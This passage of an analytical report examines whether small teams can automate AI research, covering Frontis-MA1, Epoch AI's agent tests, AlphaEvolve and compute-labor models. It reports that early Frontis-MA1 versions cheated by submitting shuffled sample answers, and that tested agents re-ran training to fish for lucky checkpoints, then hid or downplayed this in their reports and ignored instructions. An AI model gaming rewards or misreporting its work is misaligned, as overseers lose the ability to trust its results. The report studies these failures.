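A team at the Chinese company Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University went a step further and trained the model that does the experiments. *Frontis-MA1* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight model of 35 billion parameters that specializes in machine-learning engineering. The model writes programs that learn from a given set of data, for example to recognize birds in sound recordings. The paper has 24 authors, and the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *谷歌Jeff Dean离职创业押注AI自动研究，清华系团队开源35B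 AI4AI模型* (2026) reports that a fourth-year undergraduate and a third-year doctoral student led the project.

They started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the small open-weight model that Liu and colleagues used for the Mendel Gödel Machine. They wanted to teach it to draft a program, improve one, repair a broken one, and combine two into a better one. For practice, they assembled 5,758 tasks, leaving out any competition that appears in the benchmark they planned to use.

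In the supervised stage, the model learned from 26,259 examples of good solutions and useful revisions. Other models, mainly the open-weight GLM-4.7, wrote programs for the tasks, and the team ran them to select the examples. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote its own programs and was rewarded for how well they scored, with most of the weight on the best attempt in each group. Early versions learned to cheat on hard tasks by shuffling the sample answers provided and submitting them. The team therefore had another model inspect each program before it ran, and penalized any that cheated.

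The MLE-Bench Lite benchmark consists of 22 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate models. Its main score is the share of competitions in which the agent would have won a medal.

| Model | Scaffold | Medals | Human competitors beaten, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, before training | OpenMLE-Evo | 39.4% | 58% |
| Frontis-MA1 | OpenMLE-Evo | 60.6% | 76% |
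| Frontis-MA1 | OpenMLE-Evo-Max | 71.2% | 81% |
| GLM-4.7, the main teacher | OpenMLE-Evo | 51.5% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 68.2% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 72.7% | 89% |

With the scaffold held fixed, training raised the medal rate by 21 points, or 14 more medals in 66 attempts. The team repeated the training on an older Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, whose medal rate rose from 34.8% to 53.0%. Better scaffolds also helped, though in this case neither change of scaffold raised the medal rate as much as changing the weights did. Frontis-MA1 won medals in 53.0% of attempts with an older scaffold, 60.6% with the team's own, and 71.2% with an enhanced version that also draws on general lessons from other competitions.

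Frontis-MA1 also outscored GLM-4.7, its main teacher, which suggests that it did more than imitate that model. The evidence isn't conclusive, because both models' scores varied by about eight points between runs. Frontis-MA1's lead over GPT-5.5 is even smaller, and GPT-5.5 had only one run.

### The hardware behind Frontis-MA1

Yang and colleagues tested the model on modest hardware, giving it 12 hours per task on one RTX 4090, a gaming card, with half of the card's memory. FrontisAI counts this as six card-hours on the model's official page, *Frontis-MA1-35B*. At an assumed 50 cents per card-hour, each task costs $3 and the whole benchmark costs $66.

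That card ran only the programs that the agent wrote. The agent ran on other hardware, since its weights take up 70 gigabytes at full precision and a 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. The figure also excludes the hardware that trained the model, which matters more for deciding whether a small team could do the same.

For the supervised stage, FrontisAI used eight H200 chips, which fit in a single server. The examples come to roughly 270 million tokens, judging by their median lengths, and the model went through them three times. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, and this model uses about 3 billion parameters at a time:

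training compute = 6 × (3 × 10⁹ parameters) × (8.1 × 10⁸ tokens) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

Eight chips, each running at 35% of a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would finish the training run in an hour and a half. Models of this type usually train less efficiently, but even at a tenth of that speed the run would take 15 hours and cost about $360. MIRI's draft treaty would begin monitoring at more than 600 times the compute used in this run.

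Reinforcement learning costs more, because the team has to run every program before assigning it a reward. Each step involved 256 programs. FrontisAI doesn't give the hardware for this stage, but Yang and colleagues report a trial of 40 steps that averaged 51 minutes each. If each program ran for ten minutes on one card, the trial took about 1,700 card-hours and used about 50 cards at a time. That would cost $850 on gaming cards, or $5,100 on data center chips at $3 per hour. The team also had to run all the programs that its teacher models wrote, including those it threw away.

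On these assumptions, the computing cost thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of dollars, and salaries for two dozen people probably cost more. A well-funded university group could afford such a project, provided someone else had already trained Qwen and GLM-4.7. The team has published the model's weights and says it is releasing its training code, so the next group should need less money and fewer people.

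The training this money paid for was narrower than the paper's subtitle, which mentions recursive self-improvement, might suggest. Sorting things into categories and predicting numbers make up 87% of the practice tasks. The model learned to write programs that tell leaves or whale calls apart, but it never worked on training language models. Yang and colleagues say that they have not achieved recursive self-improvement, and that getting closer would require agents to help improve language models.

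Practicing on language models would cost much more. OpenRSI, a research community working with several American universities, is building a benchmark from real model-development projects. Its three sample tasks need between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run, or about $17,000 to $63,000, so a small team could afford a few runs but not 700. The largest task, further training a 122-billion-parameter model, would occupy an eight-chip server for 109 days.

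### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents can invent a new training method by themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each started with a strong older method and had to find a better one, using 3,000 chip-hours for experiments and no internet access. The benchmark to match was self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen it. At $3 per chip-hour, 3,000 chip-hours cost $9,000, and they take about 16 days on an eight-chip server, so a small team could run the same test.

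Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the older method, or 35% if we ignore how much its changes slowed training. Sol seems to have taken those changes from methods it already had access to. Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance.

Both agents also exaggerated their results. When they made no progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left its repeats out of its report entirely. A person therefore has to check each result. Without that check, an agent working in a loop would keep useless changes and build on them.

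Epoch AI then tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original, and Fable 5 didn't either, even when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that agents have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

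The test covers a single method, which Epoch AI chose because it had worked. Most human attempts to beat a strong baseline presumably fail too, and nobody publishes them. A self-improvement loop doesn't need every attempt to succeed. If one attempt in 500 found a method as good as SDPO, each success would cost $4.5 million (500 attempts at $9,000 each), which is a minor expense for a leading developer but more than a university group could afford. Low success rates therefore favor whoever can pay for the most attempts, although someone would still have to identify the one real success when the 499 failures may also be reported as successes.

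Similarly, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that in November 2026 five models, given 12 hours and H100 chips, fell short of the target on a new set of 25 machine-learning research tasks.

### Research questions without a score

Epoch AI's agents had a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which reports the experiment Salvaggio cites, gave agents no such number and had them work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and further credits for chips. The unpublished papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. They scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

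The two agents did all the engineering without help and proposed approaches much like those of the human authors. One of the papers scored three out of four for originality. But the agents rejected their best ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and both dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. Neither changed direction in any major way after that.

Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so lack of money was not the problem. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times, and no review recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of doing better experiments. They also ignored instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

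The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, and found nearly all the same failures.

### What makes the difference

Karpathy's agent succeeded because it started from a recipe that already worked, could test a change in five minutes, and could add up 20 small gains. Under those conditions, a search that fails 34 times out of 35 is still useful and takes little compute. Frontis-MA1 depended on similar conditions, since a computer could score every program it wrote.

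But agents need more than a clear score. Epoch AI's agents had one, and their small adjustments to the older method still did not come close to SDPO, which rests on a different idea about how a model should learn. They would have had to pick a promising idea, keep working on it through early failures, and tell a real gain from a lucky run. Agents did badly at this in Epoch AI's test and in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, and in Prime Intellect's runs these skills separated the best models from the rest.

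Agents can sometimes do better, as they did in Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models, though there too a computer could score every attempt.

A small team can therefore already pay for a loop that tunes training or teaches a model a well-defined skill. That may be enough to give a model a dangerous skill that a computer can score, such as breaking into practice networks. A loop that keeps making models more capable in general would need a steady supply of better methods, which agents have not so far shown they can provide. More compute might help, but in these experiments poor judgment led the agents to stop before they had used up their budgets or to waste them.

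### Whether a successor has run the next round better

No published loop has trained a successor that then ran repeated rounds of the loop better than its predecessor, though some have done part of this.

R-Zero splits one model into a challenger that sets problems and a solver that answers them. It trains the two in turn, and each new version takes part in the next round. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters gained 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks this way, according to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026). After a few rounds, though, the answers it trained on became less reliable and its performance fell.

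SEAL, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, comes closer because it trains a model to write better training material for itself. The model reads a text and writes study notes on it, and can also suggest settings for the training run. The system trains the model on the notes, tests what it has learned, and rewards it for the notes that worked best. After two rounds, accuracy on a test of learning new facts rose from 32.7% to 47.0%. Notes written by a 7-billion-parameter model worked better than those written by the much stronger GPT-4.1.

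The later SEAL model was better at one part of its own improvement. But two rounds provide almost no evidence about the gain ratio, and the researchers designed the procedure, which stayed the same throughout. Testing a single set of notes also requires a training run and a full evaluation, and repeated changes to the weights can erase older knowledge. Direct editing of weights, which Fan and colleagues tried with Qwen models, has not produced a lasting sequence of improvements either.

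The Decoder reports that at OpenAI, a large developer, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna from a fairly vague prompt. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. But Luna is not a more capable replacement for Sol. In Prime Intellect's contest, Luna closed 26% of the gap to the human record, while Sol closed 36%.

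GLM-4.7 wrote most of the examples for the supervised stage of Frontis-MA1, which now scores higher than GLM-4.7 on the benchmark. To test directly whether Frontis-MA1 would also run the next round better than GLM-4.7, another team could have both models write examples on the same budget, train a fresh copy of Qwen on each set, and compare the copies. By the estimates above, the supervised training for both copies would cost less than $1,000, plus the cost of running the programs that the two models write.

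## Whether AI-discovered optimizations need a large company's resources

Agents have not yet invented a training method as good as SDPO, but smaller improvements can also speed up AI development. AI systems have found faster ways to multiply matrices, for example, and rules that leave fewer of a company's machines idle. The best-known examples come from Google. Most such discoveries don't require the resources of a company like Google, although a few depended on data, code or hardware designs that only Google had.

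### How a program search works

Google's systems and their open rivals use the same method. A person supplies a starting program and another that scores candidates. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the search keeps an archive, but it rewrites the solution to a problem instead of the agent. Each round, it prompts a language model with a few high-scoring programs to write a better one. If the new program works, the search saves it in the archive with its score and can use it as an example in later rounds.

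*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations.

The final program can be very simple. Google's data centers constantly have to decide which machine gets the next job. A machine that runs out of memory while half its processors are free can't take more work, so those processors go to waste. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, report that a search starting from Google's existing rule found this one:

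score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processors that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Machines with higher scores get priority.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B also has 4 processors free but 80 gigabytes of free memory, so m is 0.1 and the score is −5.8. The job goes to A because its score is higher. On B, the job would have left 2 processors with 72 gigabytes, more memory than they are likely to need.

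The scorer was a simulator that replayed past workloads from Google's data centers. After the winning rule also did well on more recent workloads, Google deployed it on all its machines. On average, it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle.

### FunSearch

AlphaEvolve grew out of an earlier Google system, FunSearch. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how FunSearch was applied to open problems in mathematics. FunSearch rewrote only one short function in each program, and the researchers wrote the rest. Codey, a fast, publicly available model for writing code, proposed new versions of the function, and a search typically took about a million proposals.

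One of the problems is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each dimension, so that no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. It also found a better rule for packing items into bins as they arrive, a problem much like assigning jobs to machines. With 100,000 items, its rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum. A standard rule, which puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it, used 3.79% more.

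The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* estimates that one experiment costs $800 to $1,400. The experiment generates two million programs in two days on 15 A100 chips and five ordinary servers. The estimate assumes the use of StarCoder, a free model with 15 billion parameters, instead of Codey. On a related problem, Codey found the largest possible set in two of five runs. StarCoder never found it, but still improved on the previous record.

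Only 4 of 140 runs found the set of 512 points. If each run cost as much as estimated, one success took 35 runs on average and cost $28,000 to $49,000, which a university could still afford.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google announced in May 2025, can rewrite whole files with hundreds of lines and needs thousands of proposals instead of millions. It uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to make many suggestions quickly and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to add occasional better ones. In a test on matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues got worse results when they used only a small model. Model quality therefore matters, but the best open-weight models are now much better than Gemini 2.0 Pro.

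In mathematics, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known for the previous 56 years. On a set of more than 50 other problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

AlphaEvolve's most direct contribution to AI development was a faster kernel, a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip. Training Gemini involves multiplying very large matrices, and the kernel cuts them into tiles that fit on the chip. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the tile size that made the kernel 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of training time. The search took days, whereas engineers had needed months for such work.

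Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, work that had taken people months. It also reduced the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. Google Cloud now offers AlphaEvolve to other companies.

One AlphaEvolve customer, the payments company Klarna, doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. AlphaEvolve saved only 1% on Gemini's training, presumably because Google's engineers had already tuned it far more carefully. A small group with untuned code may likewise gain more from a search than Google did.

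### What the search costs and what the result is worth

The cost of a discovery has two parts:

total cost = number of candidates × (price of proposing one + price of scoring one)

Suppose a search needs 5,000 candidates. If generating each one with a language model costs 10 cents, generating them all costs $500. The cost of scoring them varies much more, as the table shows for processors at 5 cents an hour and AI chips at $3 an hour.

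| How the scorer tests a candidate | Price per candidate | Price of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds on one processor | 1.4 cents | $70 |
| 50 minutes of training on one AI chip | $2.50 | $12,500 |
| 100 hours on ordinary processors | $5 | $25,000 |
| 100 hours on AI chips | $300 | $1.5 million |

For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve gave each candidate a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds. Novikov and colleagues think spending about 100 compute-hours on a candidate is feasible, but on AI chips that would be too expensive for most small groups. AlphaEvolve can lower the expense by first screening out weak candidates with a quick test. If nine out of ten fail a one-hour test, the last figure in the table falls from $1.5 million to $165,000.

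A discovery is worth more to a larger operation. At Denain and Wu's prices, a 1% saving is worth $1.2 million to $5.6 million on a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but about $2,100 a year on a rented eight-chip server. The discovery is no harder to make in the second case, but someone running one such server has much less reason to look for it.

A search that costs $10,000 and cuts compute spending by 1% pays for itself within a year only if the yearly compute bill is above $1 million. Large companies can therefore profit from finding many small optimizations that a small group would lose money searching for. The small group can still copy any optimizations that others publish.

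### Open systems and their budgets

Google kept AlphaEvolve's code private, so other programmers wrote their own versions, including the open-source OpenEvolve. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) builds on OpenEvolve to improve results on a problem about grids of zeros and ones.

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a system from Sakana AI that saves money on scoring by discarding programs too similar to earlier ones before running them. It also learns which of several language models produces the best improvements. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another open system, which beat both earlier systems on six of nine problems when all three had equal budgets.

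*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes TTT-Discover, which also changes the model's weights. After each round of proposals, it trains the model on their scores, so the model gets better at that one problem. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) describes a variant, UG-TTT, that runs a much smaller model on one workstation chip.

| System | Language model | Budget | Result |
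|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | Five rented models, including Claude Sonnet 4 | 150 candidates | 2.6360 on circle packing, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.6358 |
| CodeEvolve | Several, including open-weight models | Equal to that of its open rivals | Matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems |
| TTT-Discover | gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 25,600 candidates | New records on two mathematical problems, and a GPU kernel up to twice as fast as earlier ones |
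| UG-TTT | Qwen3-8B (open-weight) | 384 candidates in 32 hours | Matched TTT-Discover on circle packing |

The figure of 25,600 candidates comes from *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026). *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that TTT-Discover's software allows 26,000 tokens for each candidate's prompt and reasoning. The candidates therefore use at most about 670 million tokens, which would cost $670 at an assumed price of $1 per million. Training and scoring would add to that cost. At $3 an hour, a UG-TTT run costs about $100.

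ShinkaEvolve's scorer allowed circles to overlap by a millionth, but shrinking each circle slightly removed the overlap and left the score almost unchanged. A second search with an exact scorer also beat AlphaEvolve but needed more candidates.

Circle packing, however, is a weak test of these systems. The task is to fit 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) finds that scores jump once the model writes a program that uses a standard optimizer from a free software library. One run did this in the 13th generation, while another kept arranging circles by hand-written rules for 437 generations. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records on related packing problems for a total of $28, using a single script that called a language model once per round.

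UG-TTT's small model did much worse on a harder problem, Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where a lower number is better. It reached about 0.3822, which is worse than both AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 and the best result before AlphaEvolve, 0.380926.

TTT-Discover is better evidence that a small group could match Google, because it set a new record on the same problem with a model that anyone can download. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* points out that nobody compared this result with the best of equally many attempts by the same model without the extra training. The training may therefore have contributed less than it seems, but the record would still have come from a downloadable model on a modest budget.

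These budgets leave out the cost of the people who set up the problem. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) cites a study of 67 problems in which a good formulation, or a hint about a relevant theorem, could determine whether AlphaEvolve made progress. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out what to ask for and how to score the results. At $200,000 a year, six months of one expert's time costs $100,000, more than most of the searches described here. A university may have such experts even if it has few chips.

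### Which discoveries only a large company could score

An outsider repeating these searches would need the same scorers. For most of the discoveries, a short program and some rented hardware would be enough.

| Discovery | What scores a candidate | What an outsider would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Circle packings and grid problems | A short program on an ordinary computer | Nothing |
| TTT-Discover's GPU kernel | Timing on a chip that anyone can rent | Nothing |
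| Gemini's matrix kernel | Timing on Google's own chips | The matrix sizes that Google's teams use |
| Data center scheduling rule | A simulator that replays past workloads | Google's workload records |
| Simplified chip circuit | Tests of the circuit design | The design |

In the last three cases, the obstacle is mainly a lack of access to private information. A company with its own data center could record its workloads and search for a rule that suits them. FunSearch had already found a good rule for the similar bin-packing problem using public and simulated data. An outsider could time matrix kernels on rented chips, though only Google could confirm that a faster one cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

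Large amounts of computing become necessary when the scorer has to train a model for each candidate. Lange and colleagues tried this on a small scale. Many current models contain dozens of small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If the router keeps choosing the same few, the others learn little, so developers add a penalty for uneven use. ShinkaEvolve searched for a better penalty by training a small model with each candidate. The model used 82 million parameters per token and trained on 2.1 billion tokens:

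compute per candidate = 6 × (8.2 × 10⁷) × (2.1 × 10⁹) ≈ 10¹⁸ FLOP

One chip running at 35% of its peak speed finishes this in about 50 minutes. Lange and colleagues could afford only 30 rounds, which by this estimate cost about $75 in chip time, or $750 if the chips ran at a tenth of that efficiency.

Lange and colleagues then tested the best penalty on a model with about five times as many parameters and 14 times as much training data. It did somewhat better than the standard penalty at all three strengths they tried. Each of these longer runs used about 70 times the compute of a search trial and would cost $170 at the same efficiency. They note that the two models had similar designs and that even the longer runs were short, so the penalty may not help the largest models.

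### Whether any of this is recursive

Google's optimizations can help improve the system that found them, because a faster kernel shortens the training of the next Gemini, which can power the next AlphaEvolve. But Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say that each round of feedback takes months. If every round cut training time by 1%, halving it would take 69 rounds. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, a 1% saving equals about three days of ordinary progress.

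Google can look for many such savings at once, and a better AlphaEvolve may find larger ones. Google DeepMind's 2026 report lists many more uses, but it doesn't compare the savings found by successive versions, so it doesn't estimate the gain ratio. People still choose the problems and decide which results to deploy.

Within a single search, AlphaEvolve can rewrite some of the instructions it gives its language model. This makes it slightly better at finding improvements, and its results on matrix multiplication got worse when Novikov and colleagues turned this feature off. TTT-Discover goes further by using the model that has learned from one round to make the proposals in the next. But the model learns to solve only one problem, and the training method stays the same. In their survey of self-improving agents, Ren and colleagues use the term "self-improvement" only for systems that can change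 their own methods of improvement.

More rounds of such training don't always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* used a simpler form of it on programming tasks, where performance peaked after one or two rounds and then fell. The paper suggests that hard problems with rare successes may need many more rounds.

A small group could build its own version of Google's loop by using an open system to speed up its training code, then using the saved compute to run more experiments. A 1% saving would allow only 1% more experiments. A gain as large as Klarna's would double the number of experiments, but the next search would start from code that was already much more efficient.

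## Whether AI research needs large experiments

A group that speeds up its training code can run more experiments on the same chips, but still far fewer than a leading developer. If better ideas can replace experiments, a small group with capable AI researchers might still keep improving its models for a long time. Otherwise, its progress will become very slow however many researchers it has, and the fourth premise of the case for frontier-only rules becomes much stronger.

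### The ceiling on extra labor

Economists often describe research with a formula that combines two inputs:

F = [aK^p + (1 − a)L^p]^(1/p)

F is research output, measured as how fast AI software improves. K is experiment compute, L is labor by people or AI agents, and a is the weight given to compute. The elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 1 ÷ (1 − p). When p is above zero, a developer can make up for missing compute with more labor. When p is below zero, each input limits what the other can achieve, just as a bakery with one oven gains something from a second baker but very little from a tenth.

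If p is −1, then L^p is 1 ÷ L, which shrinks toward zero as labor grows. The same happens for every p below zero, so with unlimited labor only the compute term is left:

highest possible F = (aK^p)^(1/p) = a^(1/p) × K

The table assumes that a is 0.5 and that a leading developer starts with K = 1 and L = 1, which gives it a research output of 1. The last column is for an actor with a thousandth of that developer's compute.

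| p | Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor | With unlimited labor | Unlimited labor, a thousandth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.002 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 0.0057 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 | 0.032 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 | 1.02 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

The rows hardly differ at ten times the labor. Early acceleration is therefore weak evidence about p, and METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before is consistent with every row.

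The smaller actor's results differ greatly between rows. If the leading developer has a million chips, the smaller actor has a thousandth of that, or 1,000 chips. These cost about $26 million a year at $3 per chip-hour, well under AB 1's spending threshold. At p = −0.4, the smaller actor could reach at most 0.57% of the developer's starting pace, even with unlimited researchers, so it would need about 175 years to make one year of the developer's progress. At p = −0.2 it would need 31 years, and at p = −0.1 it could just keep up.

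A small actor's labor is limited because its agents run on the same chips as its experiments. If it has a thousandth of the developer's labor and compute, its output is also a thousandth of the developer's, whatever the value of p.

At p = −0.2, the small actor with unlimited labor could match one week of the developer's progress in 31 weeks. These figures cover only what the small actor discovers by itself. It can also download models and copy published methods, and it may not need to go far beyond them to do harm.

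### Two answers from the same spending records

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the way OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their budgets between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If compute can easily replace labor, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. The estimate comes from this equation:

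ln(research compute ÷ staff) = elasticity × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

The resulting elasticity was 2.58. At that value, a company whose wages double relative to the price of compute will use about six times as much compute per employee. Compute and labor would then be good substitutes, and the formula would have no ceiling.

As models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu's second version therefore counts experiments instead of raw compute, measuring research compute in units of the company's current training runs. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor adds nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

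The answer depends on whether research needs large experiments or just compute, because training runs grew faster than compute became cheaper. If the price of compute falls to a tenth while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, an experiment the size of that run costs ten times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If they just needed compute, they were buying more of it as its price fell, but if they needed large experiments, they were paying more for something they couldn't replace.

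The data are too limited to show which description is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and the staff counts include people who don't do research. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu later estimated that final runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that year, which suggests a very different ratio. Using the wrong ratio matters little if the true ratio stayed the same over time. But the assumption also makes the number of large experiments the same for every company and year, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

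Their second version does allow for learning from smaller trials. If a trial a thousandth the size of the largest run is informative enough, the company can run a thousand times as many. A fixed ratio like this doesn't change the estimated elasticity. But if AI researchers became steadily better at learning from small trials, the number of useful experiments would grow without any new chips, and the ceiling would rise.

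Whitfill and Wu calculate that if the elasticity is below one, a software intelligence explosion would require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that progress would explode even with a fixed number of human researchers. They consider this fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above one, an explosion looks at least possible.

### Davidson's replies

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, argues that the ceiling is probably much higher than economic data suggest. It responds to Epoch AI's version of the argument, which cited economists' estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing. That estimate implies a p of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about six times the present pace. Estimates from other parts of the economy imply ceilings between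 2 and 100 times the present pace.

Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide. Studies of them typically cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would raise it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best. If that is right, better staff alone would exceed the ceiling of 5.7.

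The elasticity also tends to be higher over longer periods, because people find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Reorganizing a factory may take decades, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganize their own work in days or weeks. They could design better experiments, stop bad ones early, or turn to improvements that need few experiments, such as better scaffolds, so progress would depend on the route that compute limits least.

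Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute as such, and that software improvements reduce the compute each experiment needs. When training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. The number of experiments therefore grows during a software intelligence explosion even though K in the formula stays fixed.

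Someone who believes that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs matter can answer that the number of these experiments doesn't grow, because the largest runs become more capable too. Davidson responds that, by this reasoning, progress in algorithms should already have slowed. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so the number of such experiments has fallen, yet progress hasn't slowed.

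In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) replies that the leading laboratories' idea of a small experiment has changed. A trial on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small next to a full training run but far larger than independent researchers can afford. A hundred H100s cost about $2.6 million a year at $3 per chip-hour. Davidson may be right that a leading developer doesn't need experiments near the size of its largest runs, while a group with eight chips still can't run the experiments it needs.

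Greater efficiency does help small actors in absolute terms. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, the rate Scher and colleagues assume, an actor with a thousandth of the compute the leader has today could run as many experiments as the leader runs now in a little over six years. By then the leader would be running a thousand times as many, so the small actor would be closer to a harmful ability but no closer to a decisive lead.

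Davidson's best guess is that p lies between −0.2 and 0, which would mean compute wouldn't slow an explosion until its later stages. Effective training compute is the actual amount of training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software progress could become fast enough to increase it 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

### Acceleration that fades

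Research may also speed up for a while, until it is limited by whatever AI can't yet improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. Suppose a training run has two steps that take 50 hours each, and AI can speed up only one of them. Doubling the speed of that step cuts the total from 100 hours to 75, doubling it again saves only another 12.5 hours, and further speedups can't bring the total below 50. Some parts of training also have natural limits. For example, a kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

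In a METR experiment reported by Cunningham and colleagues, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. METR estimated from interviews with human contributors that their labor costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found improvements more cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. That spending covered experiments as well as model use, so a shortage of chips doesn't explain the result. Agents also seem to have lacked good ideas more than compute when Epoch AI tested whether they could invent a training method.

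OpenAI's use of compute suggests a growing role for AI labor. The company said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A developer that moves chips from experiments to agents presumably expects to gain more from the extra labor than it loses in experiments. But the share may still be small if it was tiny to begin with, and OpenAI may have started with far too few agents.

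Large companies can also get around a compute limit by buying more chips with the revenue and investment that better models bring in. A group that sells nothing is limited to the chips it has, so the fixed-compute version of the formula fits such a group better than it fits OpenAI.

In a note on their paper, two of its economists write that many bottlenecks could make an acceleration fizzle out, but that there isn't overwhelming evidence for any of them. They therefore can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR, which published the note, lists data, experiments, and the compute for training and for running models among the possible bottlenecks.

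### Measuring a method in units of compute

Small groups can test a new training method only on small models, and the result may not hold for large ones. Researchers compare methods across model sizes by their compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with a new method on 10²⁰ FLOP performs as well as one trained with the old method on 3 × 10²⁰, the gain is three. A gain below one means the new method is worse.

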